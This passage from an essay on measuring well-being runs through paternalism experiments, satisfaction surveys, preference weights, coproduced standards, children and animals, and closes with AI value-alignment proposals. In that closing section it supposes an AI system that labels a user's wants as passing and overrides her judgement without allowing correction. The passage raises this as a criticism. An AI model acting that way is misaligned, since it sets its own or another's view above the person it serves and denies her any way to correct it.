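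About 80 percent of deciders also told the chooser the odds when they could. Grossmann let some deciders impose an option as well. Among them, 24 percent of those who withheld the odds imposed an option, compared with 6 percent of those who shared them. Urban (2025), in *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic prefernces*, describes similar attitudes in an experiment by Björn Bartling and colleagues with 14,000 Americans, who strongly supported giving people information but were much less willing to take away their choice.

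But deciders sometimes use their own judgement even when they know what the chooser wants. In another part of Grossmann's second experiment, the chooser didn't know the odds, but the decider knew which option the chooser would have picked if he had known them. On Mill's principles, anyone who intervened should have imposed that option. Deciders who intervened imposed the certain €15 in 43 of the 54 cases where both people preferred it, but they imposed the lottery in only 12 of the 23 cases where both preferred that. So almost half of this second group imposed something neither person preferred. Grossmann suggests that they may have wanted to avoid feeling responsible if the chooser ended up with nothing.

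Grossmann estimates that deciders who intervened gave about a third of the weight to their own preference and the rest to the chooser's. The estimate is imprecise, and a panel considering a building might behave differently. But a third would be enough to change the result in the village. If the panel combined its own weights with the residents' average in that proportion, companionship would get 0.43 and achievement 0.57, and the panel would still choose the workshop. It would choose the club only if its own weights made up less than about 12 percent of the mix.

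Even a panel that tried to ignore its own values might misjudge the residents'. Members who care more about achievement might assume that most people do too, and so choose the workshop while trying to serve the majority. They could avoid this by asking the residents. Picking a more representative panel would also help, but the council can't tell which panel is representative until it knows something about what the residents value. It would need to know this even if the members were excellent judges of how to live, assuming that anyone could identify such people.

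### Promoting what people see as good for them

In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argued for what they call pragmatic subjectivism, the view that a government trying to improve people's well-being should not assume any particular theory of it. Out of respect for those people, it should promote what they see as good for them, such as pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for an Aristotelian. The view concerns only what governments should promote, so an official can accept it and still think that the hedonist is wrong about his own good, just as Bob's doctor can respect Bob's refusal and think it a mistake.

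Haybron and Tiberius think governments should base policy on the values that a person thinks bear on how well his life goes, not on every preference he has. A man may prefer another cigarette to going without one, but also value his health, so policy might help him give up smoking. It wouldn't do so for a smoker who had thought about it and didn't much value living longer.

A government that promotes what people see as good for themselves seems to go wrong with people like Savita, who grew up believing that women should be subservient. It might help her become more subservient. A defender of this approach can reply that well-being isn't a government's only concern. The government can protect Savita from hunger and violence because she has a right to be safe and fed, without claiming to understand her good better than she does. This reply works well for food and safety, but less well if she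 wants her daughters to leave school early, because the government then needs a view about what is good for the daughters.

In the village, pragmatic subjectivism rules out relying on the panel's weights if the residents don't share them. It doesn't settle the choice between the club and the workshop, since each would promote what some residents value. The council still has to decide whether to aim for the highest total or a more equal result.

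### Asking how satisfied people are

Instead of asking about weights, the council could ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. The British government asks people this in surveys, on a scale from 0 to 10, and leaves each person to decide what matters. If the villagers' answers matched their well-being, average satisfaction would be 5.4 with the club and 4.6 with the workshop. Some economists, including Richard Layard, want governments to judge policies this way. In its 2021 guidance, the British Treasury valued a one-point rise in one person's satisfaction for a year at about £13,000, so officials can compare a policy's effect on satisfaction with its cost.

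Haybron has argued that people can be satisfied with their lives without thinking that their lives are going well. Someone who has survived a serious illness may rate her satisfaction at 8 because complaining would seem ungrateful. If so, the council learns very little by comparing her 8 with her neighbour's 6. But the council mainly needs to know what changes when it builds something. If gratitude always adds two points to her answer, it adds them both before and after, so the difference is still accurate.

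That is a reasonable answer as long as the policy doesn't change people's standards, but a workshop might change them. Someone who learns to make furniture may start to notice how badly her own chairs are made, and report less satisfaction even though her life has improved, judged by her own values. The council also can't measure a building's effect before it exists, so it must rely on results from other villages, where people may have different values.

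People also want things other than satisfaction. Benjamin and colleagues found in their earlier survey that students would often choose a practical career even though they expected to be happier following a passion. A council that maximised satisfaction might therefore steer people towards lives they would not choose.

### Weighting many things by what people would choose

A broader index could include satisfaction and everything else people care about. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, suggest finding the weight of each aspect of well-being by asking people to choose between bundles of them. One of the 60 residents, for example, would be indifferent between 3 extra units of companionship and 7 extra units of achievement, since either would add 2.1 to her well-being. If her weights sum to 1, her indifference implies that they are 0.7 for companionship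 and 0.3 for achievement.

Benjamin and colleagues tried the method on about 4,600 Americans. Happiness and life satisfaction had high weights, but so did aspects of life related to family, health, security, values and freedom, which supports the suspicion that satisfaction leaves something out. However, some aspects with high weights may not be part of the respondent's own good. A father who chooses the bundle that is better for his family may be thinking of his children's good, and an index that also includes the children would then count their good twice, as with Harsanyi's principle.

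If a government pools everybody's answers into one set of weights, it will also get roughly the village average of 0.54 and 0.46, and the 40 will again get a club they don't much want. Benjamin and colleagues could answer that their method is meant to build an index for each individual, which would record that the club gives some residents 7 and others 3, so the council would at least know which residents the club served poorly. But estimating one person's weights accurately requires many choices, and few people will answer hundreds of questions for the council's statistics. A practical compromise would be to estimate weights for groups, such as older and younger residents, though this would help only if the groups differed in what they cared about.

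The weights can also go out of date. They measure how much a person would gain from a little more of something, and as Hooker argued, that gain shrinks as she gets more of it. Once the club has been open for a year, some of the 60 may have all the company they want and wish for a workshop instead. The council could repeat the survey every few years, but it can't replace the club each time.

### Writing the standard with the people it affects

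A survey can only weigh the things its designers thought of including. Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian argue in *Democratising Measurement* (2022) that researchers shouldn't decide alone what to include. Saying that someone has high well-being both describes her life and praises it, so anyone who chooses how to measure well-being is making a value judgement, and scientific training gives nobody special authority to make it. They think that when a measure will guide public policy, the people with a stake in it should help to write it, a process known as coproduction. They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial hardship. People who had been through hardship worked with the charity's staff and the researchers to develop an account of what thriving meant for people in their position.

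The people who come to such meetings may differ from those who stay at home, for example by having more free time or being more used to speaking in public. Even a fair draw can produce an unrepresentative group if the group is small. If the council chose ten residents by lot from the hundred, those who care more about achievement would have a majority about 15 percent of the time, although they are a minority in the village. A larger group would make this less likely, but would also make it harder for everyone to speak.

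But Alexandrova and Fabian needn't treat the meeting as a vote. If the residents talk for long enough, one of them may suggest building boats together, which nobody on the council had considered. Suppose this would give everyone 8 units of companionship and 8 of achievement. By their own weights, every resident would then get 8, more than the club or the workshop could give anyone, so they wouldn't need to agree about which good matters more. A survey is probably a better way to find out how many people hold each view, but it can't compare boat-building with the club until somebody has thought of boat-building.

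If each charity writes its own standard, their results may not be comparable. This would be a serious problem for a finance ministry that has to divide money between them, but it matters much less to a charity that wants to know whether it is helping its own clients.

### Children and animals

All these methods depend on people being able to say what they value. Older children often can, and the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives them a right to express their views and have adults take those views seriously, according to their age and maturity. But a seven-year-old may not care whether she can read at thirty, and it would be absurd for a school to give reading no weight until she does.

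Parents usually speak for young children. Parents know far more about their children than the deciders in Cologne knew about the choosers, but they may also care much more about their ideals for them. The council also can't simply ask what the children will value when they grow up, because its choice may affect what they value. A girl who spends her childhood in the workshop may become one of the people who care most about achievement, but she may not if the council builds the club instead. Like Bykvist's philosopher, she may approve of whichever life she gets.

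Alexandrova's *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017) offers an account of children's well-being that doesn't depend on what they will think as adults. On this account, a child does well if she is developing the abilities she needs for a good future, at a pace that suits her age, and is also engaging with the world as children do, with curiosity and a sense of security. So Mira's childhood might have gone badly if she had done nothing but practise scales, even if that had made her a superb cellist. This account gives adults something to check besides their own hopes for a child, though they still have to decide how much of her present well-being to sacrifice for her future.

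Animals can show what they want by what they do. In the 1970s the biologist Marian Dawkins pioneered experiments that let hens choose between surroundings. Hens from battery cages tended at first to choose a cage over an outdoor run, but came to prefer the run after some experience of it. Their first choice looks like an adaptive preference, and the remedy was to let them try both, as Mill would have recommended. Researchers can also gauge how much an animal wants something by making the gate to it heavier and seeing how hard the animal will push.

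These tests have limits. A hen can't choose an option nobody has offered her, and she doesn't know which run has parasites, so somebody who understands hens has to supply that knowledge. But animals face a bigger problem when governments rely on surveys of people. If the villagers keep a thousand hens and the council asks only the villagers, the hens will count only as much as the villagers care about them, which could be not at all, however badly the hens' lives are going.

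### Whose values an AI system should follow

A company that trains an AI system also sets one standard for many people, because the same system may advise millions of them. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed applying the informed-self view to humanity as a whole, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful AI should do what people would want from it if they were better informed and "had grown up farther together", but only where those wishes largely agree. If the 60 and the 40 would still disagree under those conditions, the AI shouldn't take sides. Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone alive, partly so that nobody would have a reason to fight over whose values the AI was given. Animals would count only if these wiser human beings cared about them, so the hens would again depend on human concern.

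Carlsmith's point that choosing how to idealise someone is already a value judgement applies here too. People who had grown up farther together might agree because they had learned from each other, or because the more persuasive had worn down the rest. Still, every way of guiding a powerful AI seems to involve some choice of this kind, and asking what everyone would want seems fairer than asking only its designers. But developers can do little with this idea today, because nobody can carry out the procedure.

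In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a method that people can try now. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI should respond in a difficult case, such as a request for advice about abortion, and tries to identify the values behind their answers. Participants then read about someone who has moved from one value to another, and say whether that person has become wiser. These judgements form a "moral graph", with arrows pointing from each value to those that people consider wiser in that situation. In a trial with 500 Americans and three contentious questions, 89 percent thought the resulting graph was fair, even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest.

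The method resembles Mill's test, except that nobody decides beforehand who the competent judges are. Values that came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top anyway. But participants can think a change wise without having experienced both sides of it, and can think a process fair when its result is mistaken. The graph improves on a simple vote by tying each value to a situation. The 60 and the 40 might never agree whether companionship matters more than achievement, but they might agree that companionship matters more to someone who has just lost her husband.

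*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Edelman, Lowe and others, argues that it isn't enough for an AI system to do what its operator wants, because the operator's aims may conflict with everyone else's. It says that institutions such as companies and regulators also need to serve what people value. The paper considers lists of preferences too crude for this purpose, because they don't distinguish lasting values from passing wants and are bad at representing goods that people can only have together, like the companionship in the village club.

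Critics can ask who decides which wants are passing. The paper says its approach doesn't require imposing any particular vision of a good life, and that could be true if people can correct a system's account of what they value. But if an AI system told Mira that her phone games were a passing want and the cello was her lasting value, and she couldn't correct it, it would be putting her teacher's judgement above hers.
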